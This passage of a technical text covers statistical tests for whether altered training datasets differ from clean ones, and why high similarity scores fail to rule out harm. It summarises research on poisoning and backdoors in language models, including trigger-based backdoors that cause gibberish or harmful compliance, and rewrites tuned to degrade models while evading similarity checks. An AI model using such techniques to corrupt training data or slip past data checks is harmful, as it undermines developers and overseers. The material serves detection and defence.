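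Suppose somebody adds the same rare word to every recipe. The average cosine similarity may stay above 0.99, but anyone who looks for the word can tell which dataset a recipe came from. The poisoned replies of Baumgärtner and colleagues were a milder case. Each reply was close to its original, but the token frequencies across all the replies shifted.

If the average similarity between paired texts is high, the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of embeddings must be small. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that any way of pairing the embeddings could achieve, so it can't exceed the average for the actual pairing. But a high average similarity doesn't limit how well a classifier can separate the datasets, because even a small difference is enough if it is consistent.

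### Reporting rare changes

If 1 per cent of records have a cosine of 0.80 with their originals and the rest are unchanged, the average over all records is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.998. Very different alterations of 10,000 records can produce the same figure:

| Altered records | Average cosine of the altered records | Average over all records |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.998 |
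| 25 | 0.20 | 0.998 |

The first row could be a round of spelling corrections. In the last row, somebody has probably replaced 25 texts with unrelated ones.

Anyone who has the pairs can avoid this problem by comparing the texts character by character, setting the identical ones aside and scoring only the rest. The report should give the number of altered records, their share of the dataset and the spread of their scores (a histogram, or at least the median and the 5th and 95th percentiles). It should also list the lowest-scoring pairs for readers to inspect. Someone should also read a random sample of the high-scoring altered pairs, since a reversed instruction can have a cosine similarity above 0.95.

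### Maximum mean discrepancy

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of texts differ by more than chance would explain, and the texts don't have to be paired. A common measure for this test is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which we can compute from embeddings.

We first choose a kernel, a function k(x, y) that is large when two embeddings are close together and small when they are far apart. The Gaussian kernel is exp(−|x − y|² ÷ 2h²), where the bandwidth h determines how quickly the value falls with distance. Then

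MMD² = average k between two clean texts + average k between two altered texts − 2 × average k between a clean and an altered text

If both datasets come from the same distribution, a clean text is on average as close to an altered text as to another clean one, and the terms cancel.

For example, suppose an embedding is a single number, from −1 for a scathing film review to +1 for a glowing one. Half the clean reviews are at −1 and half at +1, while all the altered ones are lukewarm, at 0. With h = 1, the average kernel value is 0.57 within the clean dataset, 1.00 within the altered one and 0.61 between them. MMD² is therefore 0.57 + 1.00 − 2 × 0.61 = 0.35, and MMD is about 0.6. Comparing the average embeddings would show no difference, because both averages are 0.

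Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, explain which kernels avoid that failure. With a characteristic kernel, such as the Gaussian, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The linear kernel, which compares only averages, is not characteristic. The guarantee applies to the distributions of embeddings, not to those of the texts. If an encoder gives a notice almost the same embedding after its opening hours are swapped, the MMD will hardly change.

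*A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) describes the common rule of setting the bandwidth to the median distance between all pairs of observations. The computation grows with the square of the number of texts. With 10,000 texts in each set, it requires about 200 million kernel values, so people often use a random sample.

### A classifier as a test

Another method is to train a classifier to tell the two datasets apart. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set out the procedure:

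1. Label the clean texts 0 and an equal number of altered texts 1.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training part and a held-out part.
3. Train a classifier on the training part.
4. Measure its accuracy on the held-out part.
5. Compare the accuracy with what guessing would produce.

If the distributions are the same, the classifier has a 50 per cent chance of labelling each held-out text correctly, so its accuracy on n texts has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 ÷ √n. With 1,000 texts, an accuracy above 0.526 is significant at the one-sided 5 per cent level.

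Accuracy is easier to interpret than an MMD, and the texts that the classifier labels most confidently show where the datasets differ. In one of Lopez-Paz and Oquab's experiments, a small neural network had to distinguish papers on Bayesian methods from papers on deep learning, with 216 held-out papers. The classifier test found the difference in every trial, while the standard MMD test found it in 91 per cent of trials and a faster approximation in 26 per cent. However, papers on two subjects with different vocabularies are easy to tell apart, and altered text may differ much less from the original.

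The classifier test has two drawbacks, according to *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022). It uses up some of the texts for training, which matters in small datasets, and it has low power because accuracy is a coarse statistic. A text that the classifier assigns to the right dataset with 51 per cent confidence counts as much as one it assigns with 99 per cent confidence.

If the datasets consist of pairs, it is safer to split the records at random and compare the clean versions of one half with the altered versions of the other. Both tests assume independent samples, but two versions of the same recipe have the same subject. Including both versions in a test makes the clean and altered sets resemble each other more than two independent samples would, which can hide a real difference.

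### MAUVE

*MAUVE* (2021) introduces a score that is 1 when two collections of text match. To compute it, we embed all the texts from both datasets with a language model and group the embeddings into clusters. We then calculate the share of each dataset that falls into each cluster, which gives two histograms, p and q.

We then compare both histograms with mixtures of the two, r = λp + (1 − λ)q, for values of λ between 0 and 1. For each mixture, we calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergences of p and q from r and convert each divergence D into exp(−cD), where the constant c is usually 5. The two resulting values are the coordinates of a point, and MAUVE is the area under the curve through these points.

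If the datasets have no cluster in common, both divergences at λ = ½ are ln 2 = 0.69, and both coordinates are exp(−3.47) = 0.03. A score near 0 therefore means that almost every cluster contains texts from only one dataset. The 0.00 that You and colleagues reported for rewritten news could mean this, but it could also result from formatting or from having too few texts for the number of clusters. The clean-clean control helps rule out having too few texts. If two random halves of the clean dataset also score well below 1, the sample is too small or there are too many clusters.

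Clustering also makes MAUVE insensitive to small edits. A notice with swapped hours will nearly always stay in its cluster, and then the histograms don't change.

### Permutation p-values

An MMD of 0.05 or a MAUVE score of 0.93 has no meaning until we know what chance alone would produce. A permutation test provides this for any measure:

1. Compute the measure for the real clean and altered datasets.
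2. Pool the texts, assign the labels "clean" and "altered" at random in the original numbers, and compute the measure again.
3. Repeat the second step many times.
4. Count the shuffles that gave a difference at least as large as the real one. The p-value is (count + 1) ÷ (shuffles + 1).

If 12 of 999 shuffles match or exceed the real difference, the p-value is 13/1,000 = 0.013. When the two distributions are the same, every assignment of labels is equally likely, so the test has exactly the false-alarm rate we choose, as *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) notes. This requires independent texts, so if texts come in groups, we should shuffle them by group, as we do when resampling error rates.

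### "No significant difference" is not "the same"

A p-value of 0.40 does not show that two datasets are equivalent. Liu and Gandy argue that an ordinary test can't support that conclusion because a small sample may fail to reveal a real difference, and a very large one will reveal differences too small to matter.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Its starting assumption is that the datasets differ by at least an equivalence margin, and we conclude that they are equivalent only if the data contradict this. For a single number such as the grammar-error rate, the usual method consists of two one-sided tests, one against each end of the margin. In practice, we compute a 90 per cent interval for the difference and check whether it lies entirely inside the margin. With a margin of 1.0 errors per 1,000 words either way, the possible results look like this:

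| Difference | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.5 to 1.3 | No | Not shown |
| 0.4 | −0.05 to 0.85 | No | Yes |
| 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.6 | Yes | Yes |
| 1.6 | 1.2 to 2.0 | Yes | No |

The first row is the one people most often misreport as "no difference". In the third row, the difference is real but falls within the range we agreed to ignore.

Liu and Gandy developed equivalence tests for whole distributions. One version for the MMD repeatedly resamples both datasets. Each time, it computes the MMD between each resample and the dataset it came from, then adds the two values. The 95th percentile of these sums is an allowance for sampling error. If the observed MMD plus the allowance is below the margin, we conclude that the datasets are equivalent. For example, an observed MMD of 0.05 plus an allowance of 0.04 is 0.09, so we would conclude equivalence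 with a margin of 0.10. Another version uses a normal approximation and has more power, but when the margin is small it can lead us to conclude equivalence too often, even in moderately large samples.

We should use the two controls to set the margin before looking at the altered dataset. The clean-clean control gives a lower limit, since two halves of the same dataset would fail the test if the margin were smaller than their chance differences. The rewrite control gives an upper limit, because it shows how large a shift harmless rewriting causes. Liu and Gandy also propose calculating the smallest margin at which the test reaches a chosen power. This shows how small a difference the sample can resolve, but we have to decide separately whether a difference of that size is harmless.

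### How dilution limits any such test

Poisoned texts are often a small share of a dataset, and this limits what a comparison of distributions can find. Suppose that somebody replaces a share e of the texts. Let K be the distribution of the texts left alone, S that of the originals that were replaced, and R that of their replacements. The clean and altered distributions are then

P = (1 − e)K + eS and Q = (1 − e)K + eR

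For any set A of texts, the part with K cancels:

Q(A) − P(A) = e × [R(A) − S(A)] ≤ e

The largest such difference over all possible sets is the total variation distance, so this distance is at most e. A classifier amounts to a choice of A, the set of texts that it labels "altered". On balanced data, half of the texts are altered and half are clean, so its accuracy is

½Q(A) + ½[1 − P(A)] = ½ + ½[Q(A) − P(A)] ≤ 0.5 + e/2

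At a dose of 1 per cent, no classifier can do better than 0.505 on average, whatever the altered texts contain. Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula for the power of the test gives the number of held-out texts needed to distinguish this from guessing. If ε is the accuracy above 0.5 and n the number of held-out texts,

power = Φ[(ε√n − z/2) ÷ √(¼ − ε²)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is 1.645 for a one-sided 5 per cent level. Solving for n at 80 per cent power gives:

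| Share of texts altered | Best possible accuracy | Held-out texts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.55 | 620 |
| 1% | 0.505 | 62,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.5005 | 6.2 million |

Cutting the dose by a factor of ten multiplies the required sample by a hundred. These figures assume a perfect classifier, so a real one would need more texts, plus separate texts for training. With 10,000 held-out texts and a dose of 1 per cent, even a perfect classifier would produce a significant result only 26 per cent of the time.

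The same cancellation shrinks the MMD to e times the MMD between the replaced texts and their replacements. With a Gaussian kernel, no MMD can exceed √2, so a dose of 1 per cent can't move it by more than 0.014. A margin of 0.10, taken from a control with every text rewritten, would count any dataset with 1 per cent of its texts altered as equivalent, even if the altered texts were gibberish. The control should instead rewrite the same share of texts as was altered in the dataset. If the resulting margin is too small to test, the report should state that the sample cannot show whether the datasets are equivalent.

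### When altered texts carry a unique mark

Despite the limit on accuracy, fewer than 62,000 texts can be enough. Suppose every altered text contains a string that never occurs in clean text. At a dose of 1 per cent, the probability that n random texts from the altered dataset all lack the string is 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 0.05 at n = 299, so about 300 texts are enough for a 95 per cent chance of finding the string.

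The best possible accuracy is still 0.505, because the classifier recognises the marked texts and has to guess the rest. Accuracy counts a certain identification the same as a lucky guess, so it ignores how strong the evidence from a marked text is. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) proposes a test that uses the classifier's probabilities and approximates a likelihood-ratio test. In a likelihood-ratio test, a single text that is impossible under the clean distribution can be enough to show that the dataset differs from the clean original.

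The figure of 300 also applies only if we know what to look for, because any 300 texts contain many words that occur nowhere else in the sample. If we don't know, we can take equally large samples from both datasets and search 50,000 words for one that occurs only in the altered sample. A harmless word that occurs in k texts has a 1/2ᵏ chance of occurring only there. To keep the overall false-alarm rate below 5 per cent, this chance must be below one in a million, so k must be at least 20. At a dose of 1 per cent, 3,000 texts from each dataset would usually be enough.

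Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, tested filters on poisoned data with and without such a mark. When the poisoned texts contained the made-up word "BadMagick", a filter based on word frequencies caught all of them and flagged no clean texts. Their own datasets, which made models favour a chosen person, country or religion, had no such word. The same kind of filter flagged 4.1 to 5.4 per cent of the poisoned texts in these datasets, compared with 3.6 per cent of a clean dataset.

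Dilution was not the reason, because every text in those datasets was poisoned. The researchers also trained a classifier on 2,000 examples each of clean text and four kinds of poisoned text. Its accuracy was about 30 per cent, where guessing would give 20. This is far too low to filter single texts, but it could be strong evidence about the collections. On 1,000 held-out texts, 30 per cent would be about eight standard errors above chance. A dataset can fail a two-sample test even if nobody can identify the altered texts in it. However, the overall accuracy doesn't show how well the classifier separated clean text from poisoned text, as opposed to one kind of poison from another.

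### Does the number or the share of poisoned texts matter?

The power of a two-sample test depends on the share of altered texts. The harm from at least some backdoors does not depend on that share in the same way, so a share too small to detect may still be harmful.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Larger models received more clean text, but the number of poisoned documents was 100, 250 or 500 at every size. The poisoned documents were meant to plant a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the smallest model (at the standard amount of data for its size)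 and 0.00016 per cent for the largest.

"Near-constant" is an approximation. Charts from Anthropic, which took part in the study, show that with 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised the perplexity of the smallest model's output by about 240 and that of the two largest models by 400 to 500. All of these increases are well above 50, the researchers' threshold for a successful backdoor.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and the backdoor worked about as often with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. They didn't test whether backdoors from pre-training survive realistic safety training. Anthropic says the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviour.

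These results are a problem for anyone who relies on a two-sample test. By the power formula, a test on accuracy needs at least about 2.5 × √N altered texts in a dataset of N texts, even with a perfect classifier and every text available for the test (half in clean form and half in altered form). It could therefore detect 250 altered texts only in a dataset of about 10,000 or fewer. The largest model's training data came to roughly 155 million texts of the same length as the poisoned documents, so a test would need about 31,000 poisoned ones. The trigger was unique to the poisoned texts, but a random sample would need about 1.9 million texts to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Someone who knew the trigger could find all 250 by searching the entire dataset.

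Draganov and colleagues found the opposite relationship. They fine-tuned a model on mixtures of clean and poisoned examples and counted how often it named Catholicism as its favourite religion. Doubling the poisoned examples from 2,000 to 4,000 made no difference when the clean examples also doubled, from 3,000 to 6,000, which kept the poisoned share at 40 per cent. The kind of text also mattered. With 5,000 poisoned answers to open-ended prompts, the model named the target in more than half of its replies, but with answers to less open-ended prompts it did so in fewer than 20 per cent. The comparison of different amounts of poisoned data covers one target and one student model, and the researchers had too little computing power for much significance testing.

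General degradation also seems to increase with the share of corrupted tokens. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) pre-trained models with different shares of corrupted tokens and measured how much their perplexity on clean text rose relative to a matched clean model. The increase was roughly C × eᵃ, where e is the share of corrupted tokens, and C and a changed with model size and training length.

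The exponent a determines how much dilution reduces the harm. Halder and colleagues prove that under standard smoothness assumptions a should be 2, so cutting the share to a tenth would cut the harm to a hundredth. The exponents in their runs were not whole numbers. In a simplified regression model with many rare, extreme examples, they derived exponents below 2, and under some conditions below 1. With an exponent of 0.5, cutting the share to a tenth would cut the harm only to about a third.

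### When clean data strengthens the poison

In some experiments, adding clean text made the poison more effective. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists of numbers written for a user named Michael by a model instructed to answer in German. The lists contained no German, and the fine-tuned model never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean lists written for other users, which reduced the poisoned share from 100 per cent to under 5, the fine-tuned model answered in German on 72 per cent of the prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others.

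Longer training doesn't explain the change, since training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps produced no German. With the dataset size fixed at 30,000, the effect peaked at 58.7 per cent when 30 per cent of the lists were poisoned, and was zero when all or none were.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned examples, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name) always occur together, and training links the German to the task, which is the more prominent of the two. Clean examples of the same task without German break that link, leaving the name as the explanation. The predicted strength of the effect, from 0 to 1, is

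L = 1 ÷ [1 + c/n₁ + c/(a + q × n₂)]

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with q = 1, L is 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 0.76 after adding 100,000 clean ones.

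The model never answered in German without the names. The effect also required about 500 poisoned examples, even with 100,000 clean ones. It disappeared when general instructions replaced all the clean number lists, although in another experiment, on a different kind of misbehaviour, general instructions strengthened the poison somewhat. The researchers fine-tuned two small language models, mostly by training only a small set of added parameters, and did not test pre-training.

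The four sets of results come from different settings:

| Study | Stage of training | Behaviour measured | Trigger needed? | How the dose worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Pre-training and fine-tuning | Gibberish, a change of language or harmful compliance | Yes | The number of poisoned texts mattered most |
| Draganov and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Favouring a chosen target | No | The share mattered |
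| Halder and colleagues | Pre-training | Worse prediction of clean text | No | Harm grew with the share |
| Clarke and colleagues | Fine-tuning | A trait that the poisoned texts need not display | Yes | A minimum number, plus clean texts of the same kind |

The trigger probably accounts for much of the disagreement. Clean text rarely contains the trigger, so training on it does little to change what the model does when the trigger appears. Without a trigger, the poisoned behaviour has to appear on ordinary prompts, and every clean example works against it. This would explain why the share of poisoned examples mattered in Draganov and colleagues' experiments and the number mattered in Souly and colleagues', but no experiment has varied the trigger alone.

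Clarke and colleagues' results also depended on a trigger, but their poisoned examples alone didn't teach the model to respond to it. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the unwanted behaviour came directly after the trigger in the training text, so the model may have needed less contrast to connect the two.

A percentage alone does not fully describe the dose of altered text in a dataset. A report should state the number of altered texts, their share of all texts and of all tokens, and what the remaining text consists of. If the altered texts will be mixed with other data before training, tests on the altered texts alone may underestimate their effect.

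## Why high similarity does not rule out harm

Comparing the altered text with the original shows only how the two texts differ. Harm also depends on the model that trains on the altered text, what the training rewards and what people then use the model for.

A check is a function s(x, x′) of a clean text x and its altered version x′. Downstream harm can be written as

harm = E(train(M, O, D′), T) − E(train(M, O, D), T)

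where D and D′ are the clean and altered datasets, M is the model before training, O is the training objective, T is the test task and E is the error on that task. Averaging s over all the pairs gives one number for D and D′, while harm can have a different value for every choice of M, O and T.

High similarity does not guarantee even a useful upper limit on harm, because the harm also depends on the task. Suppose somebody swaps the opening and closing hours in all of 10,000 museum notices. ROUGE-1 is 1.00 for every pair of original and altered notices. A model that learns from the altered notices to tell museums from swimming pools loses no accuracy, but one that learns to answer questions about opening hours will get nearly all of them wrong. A rule such as "above 0.95, the model loses at most two points" therefore fails for the second task, and a limit that covers both tasks has to allow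 for an almost total loss.

Two edits with the same similarity score can also affect training differently. Developers often fine-tune a model to predict only the answers, so an edit to an answer changes the text the model learns to produce, while an edit to a question changes its input.

Only text identical to the original is guaranteed to cause no harm, apart from chance differences between training runs. Limiting the harm from altered text requires a further assumption, such as one about how the model is trained. For example, differentially private training restricts how much any single record can influence the model, so the limit depends on the number of altered records, not on their similarity to the originals.

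One could also assume that the alteration resembles earlier ones whose harm has been measured. This may be reasonable for errors from scanning or file conversion, but it fails when an attacker has searched for harmful edits among those with high similarity scores.

*A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines unlearnable data as data with subtle changes that stop models from learning useful patterns while people notice little difference. Data owners use it to protect against unauthorised training. Unlike a backdoor, it lowers a model's performance on ordinary input, so an accuracy test can reveal the harm.

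### Similar questions, much worse models

Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence in *TextCloak*. They trained a language model to rewrite the questions in six datasets, including school science (ARC-Challenge), competition mathematics (MATH) and medical exams (MedQA), but kept the answers the same. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, on either the clean or the altered data and tested it on unaltered questions. For comparison, they added random tokens to the questions or applied older methods that insert or replace words.

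| Training text | Similarity | Perplexity | ARC-Challenge score | Average score, six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.00 | 17.8 | 91.9 | 69.4 |
| Five random tokens at the start | 0.91 | 28.1 | 91.3 | 67.7 |
| Five random tokens at the end | 0.97 | 28.0 | 91.2 | 66.7 |
| Textual UE | 0.97 | 21.9 | 91.4 | 67.5 |
| MEM-3 | 0.91 | 25.6 | 90.3 | 67.6 |
| MEM-5 | 0.87 | 31.7 | 90.8 | 67.1 |
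| RegText | 0.94 | 20.2 | 91.3 | 67.6 |
| TextCloak | 0.95 | 11.4 | 37.7 | 51.7 |

MEM-5's text was the least similar to the original and had the highest perplexity, but training on it lowered the model's average score by only 2.3 points. TextCloak's text was more similar to the original, and its perplexity was lower than the clean text's, yet it lowered the average score by 17.7 points. On ARC-Challenge, the model trained on TextCloak's text scored 37.7, down from 78.7 before any fine-tuning. Guessing among the four options would score about 25.

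Across the seven methods, higher similarity did not go with less harm. The rank correlation between similarity and average harm is about +0.43, whereas we would expect a negative correlation if high similarity were a sign of safety. With only seven methods, the correlation would have to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, so these results don't establish a positive link either.

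The ranking is also unreliable because the other six methods scored within one point of each other. One of the six tests, HumanEval, had only 32 programming problems, and the clean model's score on it had a standard deviation of 4.8 points across training runs. The contrast between TextCloak and MEM-5 is therefore better evidence than the correlation.

Zhao and colleagues also removed parts of the reward used to train the rewriting model. The full reward favoured rewrites that harmed a trained model and penalised those with low similarity or high perplexity. The similarity and perplexity figures in this table are averages over ARC-Challenge, MATH and MedQA.

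| Rewriting model | Similarity | Perplexity | ARC-Challenge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 0.96 | 12.4 | 42.7 |
| No reward for harm or fluency | 0.96 | 12.4 | 66.7 |
| No reward for harm | 0.96 | 13.5 | 74.4 |
| No reward for similarity | 0.48 | 7.1 | 73.0 |
| No reward for similarity or fluency | 0.12 | 20.0 | 89.6 |
| No training at all | 0.91 | 9.6 | 81.8 |

The first two versions have identical similarity and perplexity, but the models trained on them differ by 24 points. (The full method scores 42.7 here and 37.7 in the main comparison, and the paper doesn't explain why. The standard deviation over three training runs was 6.9 points, which could account for that discrepancy but hardly for a gap of 24.)

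Low similarity does not imply harm either. With a similarity of 0.12, the altered questions probably had little in common with the originals, yet the model trained on them scored only 2.3 points below the clean model on ARC-Challenge. Qwen3-8B could already answer most ARC-Challenge questions before fine-tuning, so the training may have mainly taught it how to present an answer. The altered texts could still teach that because the answer options and correct answers were intact. On MedQA, training on the same version neither improved nor reduced the model's score, which stayed at 63.6. Clean training raised it to 67.3.

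The untrained rewriter is the closest thing to a rewrite control. Its text had a similarity of 0.91 to the original, while the far more harmful text had 0.96, so a cosine check would rate the less harmful text as further from the original. It isn't a strict control, because it worked from the same editing instruction as the trained versions and the study's raters did not assess its paraphrases. Its text also lowered the ARC-Challenge score by ten points, so even ordinary-looking rewriting may reduce performance.

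### The same text with different learners

Zhao and colleagues then trained other models on the altered text. The similarity scores describe the text and were the same for every learner, but the ARC-Challenge results were not:

| Model | After clean training | After training on TextCloak's text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 37.7 |
| Phi-4 | 64.9 | 19.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 86.2 | 57.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 74.2 | 59.7 |
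| Qwen3-14B | 92.0 | 81.1 |

Qwen3-8B may have had the largest drop in scores because the researchers had used it to measure harm while training the rewriter. But how the models rank also depends on the task. Qwen3-14B lost only 10.9 points on ARC-Challenge but 27.4 on MedQA, slightly more than Qwen3-8B lost on MedQA.

Even random tokens affected the models very differently. Adding five to the end of each question lowered Qwen3-8B's ARC-Challenge score by 0.7 points and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's by 23.0, more than Llama lost with TextCloak. The paper doesn't report how much results varied between runs for the additional models, so the individual figures are uncertain. Some of the losses may also reflect the form of the answers more than the models' knowledge. Phi-4 scored 18.6 before fine-tuning, which is below chance, and 19.0 after training on the altered text. It apparently missed the benefit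 of clean training but kept the abilities it already had.

### When the score is a target

TextCloak's similarity of 0.95 is weaker evidence of preserved meaning than it looks. The formula joins each question to its unchanged answer before computing the embeddings, which raises the score. As a simplified example, suppose an encoder represents a record as the sum of two perpendicular vectors of length 1, one for the question and one for the answer. If the old and new questions have a cosine similarity of 0.60, the complete records have a cosine similarity of (1 + 0.60)/2 = 0.80. Part of each question was also the same before and after, because it contained answer options that the rewriter had to leave unchanged.

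The rewriting model was also trained to keep similarity high, losing reward whenever a batch's average fell below 0.9. A result of 0.95 therefore shows that the training met its target, not that harmful rewrites would be similar to their originals without that penalty.

A score becomes less informative once somebody optimises against it. Suppose that innocent rewrites with a similarity above 0.9 change a model's accuracy by 0 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the changes follow a normal distribution, a rewrite chosen at random will rarely lower accuracy by more than 4 points. Somebody who tries 1,000 such rewrites and keeps the most harmful one can expect it to lower accuracy by about 6.5 points, even though its similarity is still above 0.9. A search that learns from each attempt can find much more harmful ones.

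In the experiments with reduced rewards, rewriting without a reward for harm gave a similarity of 0.96 and an ARC-Challenge score of 74.4. Adding the reward left the similarity unchanged, but the score fell to 42.7. Anyone who used the first kind of text to estimate how much harm a given cosine similarity implies would badly underestimate the harm from the second.

Perplexity played a similar role in training, but the penalty applied only when it rose, so a fall from 17.8 to 11.4 went unpenalized. A check for both rises and falls from the clean baseline might flag this fall, but the untrained rewriter's text had an even lower perplexity. The fall is therefore better evidence that a language model rewrote the text than that the text is harmful.

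Checking whether the meaning survived requires a measure that the optimisation did not use. Zhao and colleagues had three people and three language models rate 20 examples from each dataset on a scale from 1 to 3. TextCloak's questions scored 2.94 for fluency and 2.91 for usefulness to a person doing the task, compared with 2.93 and 2.99 for the clean ones. The published averages combine human and model ratings, but they are better evidence than cosine similarity that the questions remained usable.

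Leaving most of the dataset unaltered made the similarity score even less informative. The researchers mixed altered questions with clean copies from the same dataset, for a total of 1,000 texts. When 20 per cent were altered, the ARC-Challenge score fell from 91.7 to 49.2 and the MedQA score from 63.9 to 31.3. With the altered texts at a similarity of 0.95, the average for the whole dataset would be 0.99. Scores were similarly low, at 40.8 and 32.0 respectively, when the clean 80 per cent came from other, similar datasets. The 20 per cent share of altered texts is still far larger than the doses in the pre-training studies described earlier.

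### Reasoning that keeps its content

TextCloak altered the text a model reads before it answers, while other researchers have altered the text a model learns to write. In distillation, developers train a smaller student model on text from a stronger teacher model, often including the reasoning trace, the working the teacher writes before its final answer. A company may want customers to read these traces without letting competitors train on them.

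*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (Ding, Cui et al., 2025) tested a method called PART, which removes conversational remarks such as "Hmm" from reasoning traces and puts intermediate conclusions before the steps that support them. The original and altered traces had an average cosine similarity of 0.950.

Word overlap was measured by searching each altered trace for the closest match to every segment of the original. With a match threshold of 0.7, the search found 91 per cent of the segments, compared with 18 per cent for traces condensed into summaries. This measure ignores where a segment occurs, so it can't detect the reordering, which was half of the alteration. ROUGE-L over the whole trace would be more sensitive to reordering.

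Students trained on the altered traces did worse on all four tests of mathematics, programming and science:

| Student model | Average with original traces | Average with altered traces |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 32.40 | 25.89 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.93 | 42.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 46.01 | 35.83 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 60.80 | 49.76 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 69.76 | 63.65 |

All five student models learned from the same altered dataset, so the similarity scores were the same for each, but their performance fell by anywhere from 6.1 to 11.0 points. Model size doesn't predict the drop, since the 14-billion-parameter model had the largest and the 32-billion-parameter model had the smallest.

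The paper's main example is the largest student's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, which fell from 54.17 to 46.88 per cent. The competition has only 30 problems. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each, so the number of correct answers fell from 260 to 225 out of 480. Repeated sampling reduces the noise in the score for each problem, but it can't make 30 problems representative of mathematics. If the change in success rate varied between problems with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the standard error of the average change would be 20/√30 = 3.7 points, about half the observed fall. Every student did worse on every test, which is more convincing than this one result.

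Ding and colleagues offer two reasons why such small edits might matter. The first concerns how strongly each token influences training. During training, the gradient determines the direction and size of each adjustment to the model. If the model gives probability pᵢ to each possible token i, and y is the token that actually comes next, the squared length of the gradient with respect to the model's raw scores is

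Σ pᵢ² + 1 − 2p_y

With a vocabulary of two tokens, if the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9, the squared length of the gradient is 0.81 + 0.01 + 1 − 1.8 = 0.02. At a probability of 0.1, it is 0.01 + 0.81 + 1 − 0.2 = 1.62, so the gradient is nine times as long when the model fails to predict the token. Student models give unusually low probabilities to remarks such as "Hmm", so these remarks account for a disproportionate share of the adjustments to the model in training. Because they tell a reader almost nothing, a semantic similarity score should change little when they are removed.

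The second reason concerns order. A reader can easily follow a conclusion that comes before its proof, but a language model writes from left to right, so a student model trained on reordered traces has to state each conclusion before writing the steps that would help it get there.

Both explanations are plausible, but the experiments don't separate them because the researchers always made the two changes together. A large gradient also shows only that a token has a strong influence, not that the influence is useful, since a random typing error would produce a large gradient too.

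The alteration was easy to detect despite the cosine of 0.950. Words typical of the removed remarks made up 2.9 per cent of the original traces and 0.4 per cent of the altered ones. A simple threshold on this frequency detected 88.3 per cent of the altered traces with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Comparing word frequencies could therefore have revealed the change, but not that it was harmful.

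### Traces that are more often correct

In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) found much larger losses after a language model rewrote the traces in a dense, formal style. They trained three small student models on solutions to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The best of them, Qwen2.5-1.5B, scored 74.9 per cent after training on the original traces and 13.6 per cent after training on the rewritten ones. A three-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 57.7 to 8.6 per cent.

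A language model judged 150 traces on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average score fell only from 4.01 to 3.83 after rewriting. Coherence, the part of the score closest to logical consistency, fell from 3.97 to 3.90. The share of correct final answers rose from 88.8 to 91.6 per cent because the rewriting model corrected some of the teacher's mistakes, so checking the answers would have favoured the altered dataset. Neither ROUGE nor embedding similarity was reported.

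Perplexity did rise, from 2.33 to 3.79, so a comparison with the clean baseline could have flagged these traces. However, two older methods produced traces with perplexities of 2.31 and 1.42, no higher than the originals. Ma and colleagues found that these traces kept repeating the same phrases, which makes text very easy to predict. They looked worst, with judge scores of 2.71 and 2.40, but harmed the students less than the well-written traces did.

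The formal style alone may not explain the harm. When Ma and colleagues asked the teacher to write in that style from the start, students trained on the result scored within 3 percentage points of those trained on ordinary traces. The researchers concluded that the rewriting step was essential. But the teacher was a much smaller model than the rewriter and may not have followed the style instruction as closely, in which case the two sets of traces also differed in style. Using the teacher as the rewriter still lowered the Llama student's score by 27.5 points, so the rewriter's size can't be the whole explanation.

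A text's similarity to the original doesn't show how harmful it is, even if more harm requires more visible changes, as these two studies of traces might suggest. Ma and colleagues describe PART as better at preserving meaning but weaker in its effect, and the survey by Li and colleagues lists a trade-off between hiding an alteration and damaging the model. Such a trade-off concerns only the greatest harm that somebody could cause at each level of similarity. With TextCloak, the greatest observed harm at a similarity of about 0.95 was already 54 points, and removing the similarity requirement made the rewriting less harmful.

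### Code that still passes its tests

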